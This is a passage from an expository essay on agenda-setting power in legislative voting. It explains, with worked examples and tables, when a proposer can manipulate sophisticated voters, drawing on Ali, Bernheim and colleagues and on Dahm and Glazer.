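If the default is again z and there is one round, x and y can both pass, and she proposes x because she prefers it. With two rounds, rejecting her first proposal therefore leads to x. If she proposes w, or proposes y intending to replace it with w in the last round, voters compare w with x and reject her proposal, so she gets x again. The same reasoning applies to three or more rounds. φ maps z to x in one step, and she can't move the outcome from x in any later round.

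The setter would do better with a fixed list. Suppose she commits to proposing w first and y second. If w passes, it then beats y. If w fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and y, and voters 1 and 3 choose w. The setter gets her favorite even though all three voters like x best, because x never comes to a vote.

Without commitment, the proposer can't rule out proposing x later. Voters would accept w only if they believed that rejecting it would lead to y. But if they rejected w and z were still the default in the last round, either x or y would pass, and she would propose x because she prefers it. Voters know this, so they reject w. Being able to propose x would help her in a single round, but with two rounds it prevents her from getting w.

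Here the proposer would rather have y as the initial default than x, even though she likes y less. She could replace y with w in a single round, but she would be stuck with x.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of their study, that their results "overturn the conventional wisdom" that foresight alone constrains a setter. That is right for manipulable problems, but in this example foresight protects the voters. If they were myopic, the setter could propose y and then w, and both would pass. Sophisticated voters reject y because they expect w to follow. Their foresight protects them only because the setter can't commit. If she could commit to the fixed list, the same voters would pass w.

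### When commitment has value

A setter who can commit to a complete plan can use any chain of majority-approved steps from the default. With real-time control, she can use only a chain in which each step leads to her favorite among the policies a majority prefers to the previous one. Ali and colleagues call the policies on that chain credibly reachable. Each default has exactly one such chain, and with enough rounds she reaches its last policy.

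In the second example, a majority approves the step from z to y and the step from y to w, so w is reachable. It is not credibly reachable, because the setter's favorite improvement at z is x, not y. A complete plan helps her exactly when she prefers some reachable policy to the one where her chain of favorite improvements ends. A fixed list is better for her than real-time control exactly when she prefers some policy within two majority steps of the default to that same endpoint.

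If the problem is manipulable and the setter has enough rounds, her chain ends at her favorite policy, so commitment can't help her. Otherwise, a fixed list can do better than real-time control, as in the second example, or only as well. The two tie if we add to the original four policies a fifth, u, that every voter likes best and the setter ranks second, after w. With real-time control, she replaces z with u and can't move on from it. With a fixed list, she can't get w either, because w loses to y and u, the only policies that beat z. But a complete plan can take her from z through y and x to w, because it lets her promise never to propose u.

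| Choice problem, starting from z | Fixed list | Real-time control | Complete plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original four policies | x | w | w |
| The same policies, with x every voter's first choice | w | x | w |
| The original four and u, with u every voter's first choice | u | u | w |

The complete plan is never worse than the fixed list or real-time control, since it can reproduce either one. Neither of those two is always better than the other.

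Even in a manipulable problem, commitment can help a setter who has few rounds. Add to the original four policies a policy v that beats z and loses to w, and let the setter rank it between y and z. With two rounds and real-time control, her favorite improvements take her from z to y to x. If she could commit to a list with w first and v second, voters would in effect choose between w and v in the first round, and w would pass. With real-time control, if w failed in the first round, she would propose y in the second, not v. A majority prefers y to w, so she needs a third round to reach w.

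## Which preferences give the setter her way

With four policies, one can check for manipulability by going through them one at a time. That isn't possible when a policy can be any point in a continuous space, so political scientists usually assume that each player likes a policy less the farther it lies from her ideal point, as in the earlier examples with a line and a triangle. Economists call such preferences Euclidean.

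Under this assumption, Ali and colleagues found that whether a problem is manipulable depends mainly on the number of dimensions, or separate issues, that a policy settles. Problems with one issue are almost never manipulable, and problems with three or more almost always are.

### One issue

On the line from 0 to 100, a default of 60 is unimprovable. The setter, whose ideal is 80, prefers only policies above 60, and the voters at 25 and 50, a majority, prefer 60 to all of those. Every policy from 50, the median voter's ideal, to 80 is unimprovable for the same reason.

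From any default, the setter reaches a policy in this range in one round, so further rounds don't help her. The problem would be manipulable only if her ideal policy were exactly 50.

The argument holds as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favorite point on the line and likes policies less as they move away from it in either direction. A voter may mind a cut of 10 from her favorite more than an increase of 10. Everything the setter prefers to 60 still lies above 60, and voters whose favorites are 25 and 50 still like all of it less than 60.

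### Two issues

Now let a policy consist of two numbers, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, each measured from some reference level so that it can be negative. The ideal points are:

- Setter: (10, 0)
- Voter 1: (4, 0)
- Voter 2: (0, 3)
- Voter 3: (0, −3)

The voters' ideal points form a triangle, which is their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of them. The setter's ideal point lies outside the triangle, 6 units beyond voter 1's.

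Suppose the default is (7, 0). The setter prefers only policies less than 3 units from (10, 0), all of which have a first number above 7. Voter 1 is 3 units from the default and would be farther from any of these policies. Voters 2 and 3 also dislike an increase in the first number. Raising the second number can offset this for voter 2 but moves the policy away from voter 3, and lowering it does the opposite. At least two voters therefore oppose every policy the setter prefers to the default, so (7, 0) is unimprovable.

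The argument works for every policy on the straight line from voter 1's ideal to the setter's. Voters 2 and 3 never agree on a change from such a policy unless voter 1 wants it too, so voter 1 plays the same role as the median voter when there is only one issue. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues draw a case of this kind in *Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*. They note that manipulability fails in the same way for any odd number of voters if the setter's ideal is outside the hull and no three voters' ideals lie on one line.

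A default chosen at random would almost never fall on that line, but the setter may move the policy there herself. Suppose the default is (7, 4), which is 5 units from her ideal and 5 from voter 1's. Her favorite improvement is just short of (9, 0), which is slightly closer to voter 1 than the default and reduces voter 3's distance from 9.9 to 9.5. The setter is then about 1 unit from her ideal and can't get closer. Approaching more slowly wouldn't help her, because voters know that they can reject everything until the last round and still get the policy near (9, 0). Defaults near (7, 4) have similar results, so she falls short from a whole region of starting points.

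If the default is bad enough, the setter still gets exactly what she wants, as she does on the line. If voting starts at (−12, 0), all three voters prefer (10, 0), so she needs only one round.

This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, by which two dimensions are enough for majority votes to lead from almost any point to almost any other. The table follows one such chain of votes from (7, 0), where the setter is stuck, to her ideal point.

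| Policy | Voters who prefer it to the one before | From setter | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (7, 0) | | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (−6, 0) | 2 and 3 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| (1, 9) | 1 and 2 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| (10, 0) | 1 and 3 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Myopic voters would pass all three proposals. Sophisticated voters would reject the first one if the setter has real-time control. She would propose a policy 16 units from her ideal only to reach an outcome she likes better than (7, 0), and a majority prefers (7, 0) to any such outcome. With sophisticated voters, the chain is useful to her only if she can commit to a complete plan.

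With three voters, the problem is manipulable if the setter's ideal lies inside the triangle formed by the voters' ideals. She needs two voters to support any change. If the current policy lies outside the triangle formed by her ideal and those of two voters, all three people gain from moving to the nearest point in it. A policy that she cannot improve on must therefore lie in all three of the triangles she forms with pairs of voters. When her ideal is inside the voters' triangle, these three triangles meet only at her ideal, so she can improve on every other policy. With five or more voters, having her ideal inside the convex hull of the voters' ideals is not always enough.

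### Three or more issues

With three issues, the setter's location hardly matters. Ali and colleagues use a condition called non-coplanarity, which requires that no four of the voters' and setter's ideal points lie in the same plane. With more than three issues, the condition must hold for every set of three issues taken alone.

By their Theorem 4, the problem is manipulable if there are at least three issues, preferences are Euclidean, and the ideal points are non-coplanar, meaning that no four of them share a plane. Almost every arrangement of ideal points is non-coplanar. If the points were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance that any four would share a plane is zero. A small enough shift in the ideal points can't break the condition, and if it fails, an arbitrarily small shift can restore it.

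The proof shows that for any policy other than the setter's ideal, there is a nearby one that she and a majority both prefer. It first moves the policy sideways to gain a majority's support, then slightly toward her ideal.

Adding a third issue to the two-issue example shows how this works. Suppose voter 1 wants 2 on the new issue, while voters 2 and 3 and the setter all want 0. Voter 1's ideal is now (4, 0, 2), which no longer lies in the plane containing the other three ideals. Suppose also that the default is (7, 0, 0), where the setter was stuck before, with the new issue already at her ideal of 0.

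The setter's ideal differs from the default only in having a higher first number. A sideways move keeps the first number at 7 and changes the other two. Before the third issue was added, no sideways move could win a majority, because voters 2 and 3 wanted opposite changes in the second number and voter 1 wanted none. But voter 1 now wants the third number to rise, so raising the second and third numbers by 0.3 each pleases voters 1 and 2.

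| Policy | From setter | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default (7, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| After the sideways move (7, 0.3, 0.3) | 3.03 | 3.46 | 7.51 | 7.74 |
| After the move toward her (7.1, 0.3, 0.3) | 2.93 | 3.55 | 7.60 | 7.84 |

The sideways move puts the policy only 0.03 farther from the setter's ideal. If the policy starts at distance D from her ideal and moves sideways by a small amount t, the distance becomes √(D² + t²), which is about D + t²/(2D). Her loss therefore shrinks with the square of t (a second-order loss), while the voters' gains shrink only in proportion to t. Halving the sideways move would cut her loss to a quarter but leave voters 1 and 2 with roughly half their gains.

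The second step is to move the policy a small distance e straight toward her ideal. This brings it closer to her ideal by nearly e and takes it at most e farther from any voter's ideal. If t is small, she can choose an e that is larger than her loss from the sideways move but smaller than the gain of each voter in the majority. In the last row of the table, the policy is closer than the default to her ideal and to those of voters 1 and 2.

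### Why a majority always exists for the sideways move

With more voters, one has to show that some sideways move wins a majority. Take a policy x that is not the setter's ideal, and let S be the plane through x perpendicular to the line from x to her ideal. The setter's favorite point in S is x. Each voter's favorite point in S is the one closest to that voter's ideal.

Non-coplanarity limits how many voters' favorite points can lie on a line through x in S. If three did, those voters' ideals and the setter's would all lie directly above or below the line, and so in the same upright plane. The condition rules out four ideals in one plane, so the line can contain at most two voters' favorite points. For a similar reason, at most one voter's favorite point can be x. If two voters' were, their ideals and the setter's would all lie on one line, and that line shares a plane with any fourth point.

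Now choose a voter whose favorite point is not x, and draw the line through x and that point. At most one other voter's favorite point is on this line, so at least n − 2 of the n favorite points are off it. Since n is odd, at least (n − 1)/2 of those are on the same side. A small move from x toward that side, perpendicular to the line, pleases all of these voters. Tilting the move slightly toward the chosen voter's favorite point pleases her too, without losing the others. Together they are at least (n + 1)/2 voters, which is a majority.

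With only two issues, S is a line rather than a plane, so a move can't be tilted within it. The voters on either side of x can then balance exactly, with one voter's favorite point at x itself, as at (7, 0). In a plane, this balance would also require the other voters to form pairs pulling in exactly opposite directions, which non-coplanarity rules out.

When there are more than three issues, Ali and colleagues pick three, including at least one on which the policy differs from the setter's ideal. They hold the others fixed and apply the same argument.

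### Voters who nearly agree

The theorem can apply even when voters nearly agree. Suppose every voter's ideal point lies within 0.01 of the default policy, and the setter's ideal point is 10 units away from the default. As long as no four ideal points share a plane, the problem is manipulable. With enough rounds, the setter can bring the policy as close as she likes to her own ideal, even though every voter would end up about 10 units worse off than at the start.

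As in the four-policy example, the voters never get to choose between the initial default and the setter's ideal, and they can't count on one another to reject every proposal.

A fixed list would be nearly useless to this setter. The yolk's radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having an unbeaten policy. The yolk can't be larger than the region that contains the voters' ideals, so r is at most 0.01. The covering bound then keeps the outcome within 4r, or 0.04 units, of the yolk's center.

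Real-time control would be slow here too, because moving far from a small yolk takes many majority votes, as Feld, Grofman and Miller showed. Each round can move the policy outward by at most 2r, or 0.02 units, so moving it 10 units out takes at least 500 rounds.

The result is less alarming for voters who nearly agree, because the number of rounds the setter needs grows without limit as they approach exact agreement. A legislature of such voters with time for only ten votes before a deadline would end up very close to where its members want to be. If the voters agreed exactly, their common ideal would be a Condorcet winner, and no number of rounds would move the policy from it. The setter also needs voters to act on tiny differences, so a small reluctance to change the policy could stop her.

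### Adding an issue

When one or two issues are up for decision, a setter can benefit from bringing in others. Ali and colleagues point out that this works even if the additional issue already stands exactly where she wants it. Any change to that issue would be a loss for her, but it gives her something to trade.

In the example with three issues, the setter starts at (7, 0, 0), where she would be stuck forever if there were only two issues. The table shows her favorite improvement in each of three rounds. It assumes that indifferent voters vote yes, so she leaves the voters whose support she needs no better off than they were under the previous policy.

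| Policy | Voters willing to accept it in place of the one before | Setter's distance from her ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (7, 0, 0) | | 3.00 |
| (7.18, 0.50, 0.38) | 1 and 2 | 2.89 |
| (7.40, −0.06, 0.80) | 1 and 3 | 2.72 |
| (7.44, −0.06, 0) | 2 and 3 | 2.56 |

Voter 1 wants the third number to be 2. The setter raises it from 0 to 0.38 and then to 0.80, and in return voter 1 accepts a higher first number. In the third step, she moves the third number back to 0 with the support of voters 2 and 3, who never wanted the increase and who accept a slightly higher first number in exchange. Over the three steps, the first number has risen from 7 to 7.44.

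If voter 1 is sophisticated, she can foresee this but can't prevent it. With three rounds, every vote is in effect a choice between the last two policies in the table, and voters 2 and 3 accept the last one. The setter could also use the mirror image of this path, with voters 2 and 3 swapped. With many more rounds, the policy would approach (10, 0, 0). The setter needs the third issue to achieve this, even though that issue would end up almost exactly where it began.

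The setter risks nothing by reopening the issue, because with real-time control the final policy is never worse for her than the initial default. If the decision is about a single number, she needs two more issues rather than one. Money she can move between voters serves the same purpose, wherever their ideal points lie.

The ideal points must also not all lie in one plane once the new issue is added. If voter 1 had wanted 0 on the third issue like everyone else, all four ideal points would still have been in one plane, and (7, 0, 0) would have remained unimprovable. If she had wanted 0.01, the problem would have been manipulable, but the setter could have offered her very little in each round.

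### When several issues are not enough

Even with many issues, the legislators' ideal points may not spread out in many directions. Suppose each legislator's place on a single left-right scale determines her position on every issue. If the positions change in proportion to one another along the scale, the ideal points all lie on one straight line. The median legislator's ideal is then a Condorcet winner, so the problem isn't manipulable unless the setter shares that ideal.

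Such perfect alignment is a coincidence in the sense of Theorem 4, and even a slight departure from it would normally restore manipulability. But if the departure is slight, the yolk is small, and the setter needs a great many rounds to move the outcome far from the median. For a setter with limited time, how far a real legislature is from perfect alignment therefore matters more than whether the theorem's condition holds exactly.

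The theorem also assumes an unlimited policy space, whereas real budgets have a floor and a ceiling. This makes little difference. Ali and colleagues note that in a bounded, convex space, the same argument works for every policy away from the edges, and for those on the edges as long as no player's ideal point is on an edge.

Euclidean preferences are a more serious restriction. They imply that a voter cares equally about a unit of change on every issue, and that her view of one issue doesn't depend on what happens with another. Part of the proof holds more generally. Ali and colleagues show that with three issues and smooth preferences that have no dents, any policy short of the setter's ideal is improvable if no four players' gradients there lie in a common plane. (A player's gradient is the direction in which her satisfaction rises fastest. The setter's must not be zero.)

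With Euclidean preferences, each player's gradient points straight at that player's ideal point, so checking the ideal points once covers every policy. With other preferences, the gradient can point elsewhere depending on the policy, so one would have to check the condition at each policy, and it may fail at some.

*Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, an unpublished 2023 paper by John Duggan and Zizhen Ma, has a related result for general preferences. It concerns constrained core points, which are similar to unimprovable policies. As Ali and colleagues summarize it, the result requires four or more issues and utility functions that are smooth and strictly concave, so that each further step toward what a player wants is worth less to her than the last. For almost all such functions, in a topological sense, no constrained core point exists in the interior of the policy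 space. This covers many more kinds of preferences than Theorem 4 but requires one more issue.

A rough count of equations suggests why a fourth issue helps. With three voters, a policy can be unimprovable if one voter's gradient points exactly opposite to the setter's and the other two voters want exactly opposite moves perpendicular to the setter's gradient. With three issues, the first condition gives two equations and the second gives one. Three equations in three unknowns can have isolated solutions, and a small change in preferences would move these solutions but not remove them. With four issues, the conditions give five equations in four unknowns, which would have a solution only by coincidence.

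Euclidean preferences avoid the problem even with three issues. Voter 1 and the setter want to move policy in opposite directions only on the straight line between their ideals. The sideways moves that the other two voters want are the same at every point on that line. Those two moves are therefore opposite everywhere on the line or nowhere on it, and they can't be opposite everywhere because the four ideals don't lie in one plane.

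### Short lists of policies

Theorem 4 does not cover a committee choosing from a short list. Ali and colleagues note that, for any finite list, manipulability holds for a substantial share of possible preferences but not for almost all of them.

Only the setter's favorite policy can improve on her second favorite, so manipulability requires that a majority prefer her favorite to her second favorite. If the setter and an odd number of voters each rank the policies at random, this condition fails half the time, however many policies there are. The policies she ranks lower must also be improvable, which makes manipulability even less likely.

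With three policies and three voters, the chance of manipulability is 37 in 108, or about 34 percent. In 34 of those 37 cases, the setter's favorite is the Condorcet winner, so her success has little to do with agenda power. The other 3 involve a majority cycle.

When a long list of policies approximates a continuous space, the setter loses very little by getting stuck at her second favorite. If a legislature can set three budgets only in whole dollars, for example, her second favorite policy may be a single dollar away from her favorite. Ali and colleagues' approximate result for such cases therefore requires only that the continuous problem be manipulable, not the list that approximates it.

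## Dividing money: why three rounds can be enough

On the line from 0 to 100, the setter with an ideal of 80 could not move a default of 60, but she can if she may attach payments to a proposal. Suppose each player values a one-point move at $1. The setter can propose moving to 61, charging the voter at 25 $6, and splitting that money equally among herself and the other two voters. The voter at 50 loses $1 from the move but receives $2, so she votes yes. The voter at 75 gains from both the move and the payment, so she also votes yes and the proposal passes.

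Ali and colleagues show that a setter can always find a trade of this sort in what they call a distribution problem. This is a choice problem in which every policy has two properties:

- **Scarcity:** if a player has less than the most she could get, then either some other player has more than her own minimum, or everyone would prefer some other policy.
- **Transferability:** if a player has more than her minimum, then some other policy would make everyone else better off.

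Scarcity means that a player gets less than the maximum only because something goes to someone else or is wasted. Transferability means that the group can take from one player and leave every other player with more, even if some of what it takes is lost in the transfer.

To see why such problems are manipulable, take any policy that is not one of the setter's favorites. By scarcity, either some other policy is better for everyone, or some voter has more than her minimum. In the second case, by transferability, some other policy is better for the setter and all the remaining voters. Either way, the setter and at least n − 1 of the n voters agree on an improvement.

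That is far more than a majority, so the setter can improve on every policy except her favorites under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto (Theorem 5).

### A dollar and three voters

The simplest distribution problem is dividing a dollar among the setter and three voters, each of whom cares only about her own share. In this example, the default gives the voters $0.50, $0.30 and $0.20, and the setter nothing.

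In a single round, the setter needs two votes, so she can take everything from one voter if she leaves the other two voters' shares unchanged. She takes the largest of the three shares. The table shows this step repeated over three rounds.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
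| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The voters foresee all of this. As in the four-policy example, a rejection leaves the setter with one round fewer, so she would end with 0.80 instead of 1.00. Each of the three votes is therefore in effect a choice between the last two rows of the table.

Voter 3 would keep her 0.20 if a proposal failed, so she votes no every time, even in the first two rounds, when the proposal doesn't change her share. Voters 1 and 2 end with nothing whether a proposal passes or fails, so they are indifferent, and they vote yes every time. In the first round, voter 1 votes to give up her own 0.50, which she would lose even if the proposal failed.

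The table also shows where the process would end with fewer rounds, but the supporters would be different. With only one round, voters 2 and 3 would pass the proposal because both keep what they have. With two rounds, the choice would be between the second and third rows, and voters 1 and 3 would vote yes at the expense of voter 2. Each extra round thus leaves one more voter with nothing, and the voters who have already lost everything help pass the proposal that does this.

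### More voters and higher quotas

Suppose there are n voters and a proposal needs q votes, where q is less than n. The setter doesn't need the votes of n − q people, so with each additional round she can take everything from n − q more voters, until she has the whole dollar. Ali and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. The theorem covers every distribution problem in which no player is indifferent across a whole region of policies, and it assumes that voters break ties consistently.

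For 101 voters, the numbers are:

| Votes needed | Voters who can lose everything in each step | Rounds that suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 50 | 3 |
| 67 | 34 | 3 |
| 68 | 33 | 4 |
| 76 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 101 | 0 | no number |

Three rounds are enough for any quota of up to two-thirds of the voters. With 101 voters, this includes a quota of 67, which is slightly less than two-thirds. A rule requiring at least two-thirds would need 68 votes and a fourth round.

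Under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter to take everything when the number of voters, n, is odd and at least three. She takes everything from n − 1 voters in the first two rounds and takes the remaining voter's share in the third. This result is much stronger than the one for policies in space, where a setter facing voters who nearly agree might need hundreds of rounds and might only come close to her ideal.

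The proposer may need even fewer rounds if some voters start with nothing. In their proof, Ali and colleagues count only the voters who have something to lose, so if only 40 of the 101 voters start with any of the dollar, one round is enough under simple majority rule.

Unanimity is different because n − q is then zero. If the default divides the whole dollar, the setter can gain only if some voter loses, and that voter can block the proposal. The default therefore stands, no matter how many rounds there are. If only one voter has a veto, it protects only her. In the example, if voter 3 had a veto, the setter would still take the other two voters' shares and end with 0.80.

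Some voting rules treat voters unequally without giving anyone a veto. For these, Ali and colleagues prove that n rounds are enough, since the setter can take everything from at least one voter in each round. They conjecture that the exact number of rounds needed is the Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. For quota rules, this equals n/(n − q) rounded up.

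The conjecture fails for some unequal rules. Suppose three towns each have one rich voter with 0.30 and one poor voter with 0.03, and the setter has the remaining 0.01. A proposal passes if all four voters from any two towns support it, or if all three poor voters do. The Nakamura number is three, because any two winning coalitions overlap but no voter belongs to all three two-town coalitions. The setter's favorite improvement is to take 0.90 from the three rich voters with the votes of the poor. After that she can take from only one poor voter at a time, so she needs four rounds in all. She would need only three if she took everything from one town at a time, but she can't commit to passing up the 0.90.

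### Voters with nothing at stake

In the dollar example, voters 1 and 2 are indifferent every time they vote yes. The result would be less convincing if it depended on a convenient assumption about how indifferent voters behave.

Many models of bargaining assume that indifferent voters always support the proposal. Ali and colleagues let a voter break a tie either way, as long as she breaks it the same way whenever she faces the same two final outcomes. They call an equilibrium non-capricious if voters do this and the final outcome depends only on the current default and the number of rounds left.

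This is enough because of how voters 1 and 2 must vote in the last round. Suppose voter 3 still has her 0.20 and the setter has the rest. If voters 1 and 2 refused to vote for a proposal that gave them nothing, the setter could win their votes by offering each of them a tenth of a cent, or any smaller positive amount. The setter would then have no best offer, so the only possible equilibrium is one in which they vote for the proposal even though it gives them nothing. Consistent voters must then make the same choice in the first and second rounds, since they are choosing between the same two final outcomes.

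Without consistency, the setter can fail to get everything. Ali and colleagues describe a "capricious" equilibrium in which indifferent voters vote yes in the last two rounds and no in every earlier round. With three rounds, the setter will end with everything if the first proposal passes, and voter 3 will keep 0.20 if it fails. Voters 1 and 2 get nothing either way, so they vote no, as does voter 3. The proposal fails, and the setter ends with 0.80. Adding more rounds doesn't help her, because the voters reject every proposal that would change the outcome until two rounds are left.

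The setter cannot solve this by paying voters 1 and 2 a cent each in the first round, because two rounds remain in which she would take everything from two of the three voters. She can let voter 1 keep something by proposing 0.01 for voter 1 and 0.02 for each of the others, since she would later take the two larger shares. That wins voter 1's vote. Voter 2 votes no because she ends with nothing whether or not the proposal passes, and voter 3 votes no because she would lose her 0.20. The setter needs two votes but can make a lasting payment to only one voter. Under the closed rule, a small payment would work because the setter could not take the money back.

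With two rounds left, small payments do work. The setter can propose 0.01 for voter 1, 0.31 for voter 2 and 0.21 for voter 3. In the last round she would take voter 2's share, which is the largest, and leave the other two alone. Voters 1 and 3 would each be a cent better off than if the proposal failed, so they vote yes. Smaller payments would work too, so she can count on almost 0.80 however voters resolve ties. Only the last 0.20 depends on the assumption about ties.

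The same reasoning applies to larger groups under simple majority rule. Inconsistent voters can protect at most the smallest initial share, which cannot exceed 1/n of the dollar. With 101 voters, that limit is less than one cent.

The assumption matters much more when the quota is high. Suppose 101 voters start with equal shares and a proposal needs 76 votes. In two rounds, the setter takes everything from 50 voters and leaves 51 with their money. No proposal in an earlier round can leave more than 51 voters with anything after the last two rounds, so at least 25 of its 76 votes must come from voters who end up with nothing whether or not it passes. If those voters vote no, 51 voters keep their shares, and the setter gets slightly less than half the dollar instead of all of it.

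Ties do not arise if the policies come from a list in which no player is indifferent between any two. In the last round, the setter then has to make voters 1 and 2 slightly better off to win their votes. They know this in advance, so they have a strict reason to vote yes in earlier rounds too. If the list is fine enough and there are enough rounds, the setter gets as close as she likes to the whole dollar in every equilibrium. The list of divisions in whole cents does not meet this condition, because many of them give the same voter the same number of cents.

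So if voters are selfish and look ahead, the setter can reliably take most of the dollar under simple majority rule. She can take all of it, or do nearly as well under a demanding quota, only if people with nothing to gain vote for her every time.

### Local projects and overspending

In pork-barrel politics, legislatures decide which local projects to fund and who pays for them. They rarely divide up a sum of cash. Ali and colleagues analyze a version of pork-barrel politics in which each project has a total benefit and a total cost, and a policy specifies which projects go ahead and how to divide the benefits and costs of each.

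Suppose a bridge is worth $10 million and costs $6 million, while a stadium is worth $4 million and costs $9 million. The group would do best to build only the bridge, for a net gain of $4 million. The setter would rather build both, taking all $14 million of the benefits and leaving the voters all $15 million of the costs, which would lose the group $1 million overall. She wants every project that has any benefit, however much it costs, because she doesn't pay for it.

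Pork-barrel politics doesn't quite fit the definition of a distribution problem. Transferability requires that taking more from one voter can help the setter, but this fails once she has every benefit and the voters share the costs. The failure doesn't affect manipulability, because she already has her favorite outcome at that point. At any outcome she likes less, some project remains unbuilt, some benefit goes to a voter, or she pays some of the costs. In each case, a change at one voter's expense can help her and all the other voters.

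If the default is to build nothing, she needs only one round. She can propose both projects, charge the full $15 million to voter 3, and give voters 1 and 2 a small share of the benefits. Both vote yes, and she keeps almost all of the $14 million.

The setter overspends because she can push costs onto people who voted no. Ali and colleagues also consider decisions combined with cash payments when every player can opt out and get zero. The setter then can't leave any voter with less than zero, so the most she can take is the total net gain. She would build only the bridge and keep the $4 million. The voters again end up with nothing, but the group doesn't waste money on the stadium.

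In both versions, the setter's power comes from being able to move benefits around, even though she ends up giving none away. She therefore has a reason to attach spending or payments to any decision where she would otherwise get stuck.

### Votes now for benefits later

Under the amendment procedure, nobody receives anything until the voting is over. But a real legislature passes a new budget every year, so a setter who keeps her position can reward this year's supporters next year. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, show how much she can gain from this in a model with just two periods.

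Three legislators vote on proposals from a setter, who does not vote. In each period, she proposes to spend a dollar, which the legislators finance with a tax of 1/3 each. If the proposal fails, there is no tax and no spending in that period. In the first period, she must give all three legislators the same amount. In the second, she may divide the dollar as she likes.

The second period is a take-it-or-leave-it vote. The setter needs two supporters, so she gives 1/3 to each of two legislators, which just covers their tax, and keeps 1/3. The third legislator pays the tax and gets nothing. The setter doesn't care which two she includes, so she can announce in the first period that she will choose at random among those who vote yes, and will include those who vote no only if fewer than two vote yes.

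The agenda setter now proposes to keep the entire first dollar. If a legislator expects the other two to vote yes, she expects the proposal to pass and to owe the tax however she votes. If she votes yes, she has a 2/3 chance of receiving 1/3 in the second period, which is worth 2/9 on average. If she votes no, she gets nothing. All three legislators therefore vote yes, passing a policy that costs each of them 1/3 and benefits none of them.

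They could not easily agree to vote no instead. If all three planned to, any one of them could switch to yes without changing the result, and she would then be certain to be one of the two the setter rewards.

These legislators vote yes because no single vote is decisive. Ali and colleagues assume that each voter acts as if her vote decides the result, which would rule out this equilibrium. Dahm and Glazer therefore ask what the setter would have to pay if a single vote did decide the result. Let δ be the value today of a dollar in the second period. A decisive legislator votes yes if she receives at least (2 − δ)/6 in the first period. If she values the two periods equally (δ = 1), this is 1/6. The setter then keeps half of the first dollar rather than all of it, and each legislator still loses 1/6 in that period.

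Between these two extremes, the price depends on how likely a vote is to be decisive. In one variant, one legislator may vote no on principle, which would make the other two votes decisive. If δ is 1 and the chance of that no vote is at most 4/7, the setter pays nothing.

The setter's threat is credible only because she is indifferent about whom to include later. This result also depends on ties, though here the setter breaks them. Dahm and Glazer argue that it is not fragile, since a supporter needs only a somewhat better chance of a reward than an opponent. A setter who resents her opponents would also have her own reason to carry out the threat. Dahm and Glazer recount how Senator James Buckley tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill in committee. The other members rejected all his amendments but cut the projects in his home state.

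A unanimity rule in the second period would remove the threat, because the setter would need everyone's vote and could not exclude anyone. Any lower quota would leave it in place. Even with a secret ballot, where the setter cannot tell who opposed her, she can make a similar threat if some legislators may leave between the periods. She can threaten to favor newcomers whenever the first vote is not unanimous, which gives each legislator a reason to vote yes.

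The setter does worse if the first policy stays in force as the default for the second period, as an entitlement program would. If that policy gave her everything, she would never propose to change it, so her supporters could expect no reward. At best, she can cover the taxes of two legislators from the start and keep 1/3 of the dollar in each period. An evolving default helps her under the amendment procedure, where she can build on each success, but it hurts her here because it leaves her no second budget to hand out.

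Legislators may also resist together if there could be many periods. Suppose that after each period there is some chance of another, and that everyone learns which period is the last only when it begins. The legislators agree to reject every proposal until the last period. If one of them votes yes before then, they all punish her by approving the setter's next exploitative proposal, which hurts them too. Dahm and Glazer's condition implies that the agreement holds if the chance of another period is at least 1/3. But the game also has an equilibrium in which the legislators approve exploitative proposals in every period before the last.

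## How many rounds, and whether one is the last

In Dahm and Glazer's model, legislators can hold out against the setter when nobody knows which period will be the last. A known last round also matters under the amendment procedure. Extra rounds can help the setter but never hurt her when there is one, but otherwise she may end up with less than a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal would have given her.

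### Counting rounds when the end is known

When everyone knows how many rounds there are, the setter can always waste one by proposing the current default, so she can do at least as well with five rounds as with four.

When policies vary continuously, the limit of |X| − 1 rounds no longer helps, so it is harder to say how many rounds the setter needs. For their approximate result, Ali and colleagues count gains instead of policies, measuring each player's satisfaction as a number called utility. Fix any distance d from the setter's best possible result. In a manipulable problem, there is then a minimum gain g, greater than zero, such that whenever the setter is at least d short of her best, some alternative gives her and a majority of voters at least g more utility each.

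Manipulability alone guarantees only some gain at each policy. If the policy space is also closed and bounded and preferences are continuous, the gains can't shrink toward zero along a series of policies that each leave the setter at least d short. Some of the policies in such a series cluster around a limiting policy, which also leaves her at least d short. At that policy, some alternative offers her and a majority a positive gain. The same alternative offers them nearly as much at every policy close by, so the gains in the series can't shrink to zero.

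Let R be the difference in utility between the setter's best and worst policies. While she is at least d short of her best, each additional round is worth at least g to her, and she can gain g at most R/g times. Real lists of policies are finite, so the best alternative may not be on the list. But a fine enough list will include a policy so close to that alternative that using it instead lowers each player's utility by at most g/2. Each round is then still worth at least g/2 to her, so 2R/g rounds, rounded up, are enough to bring her within d of her best.

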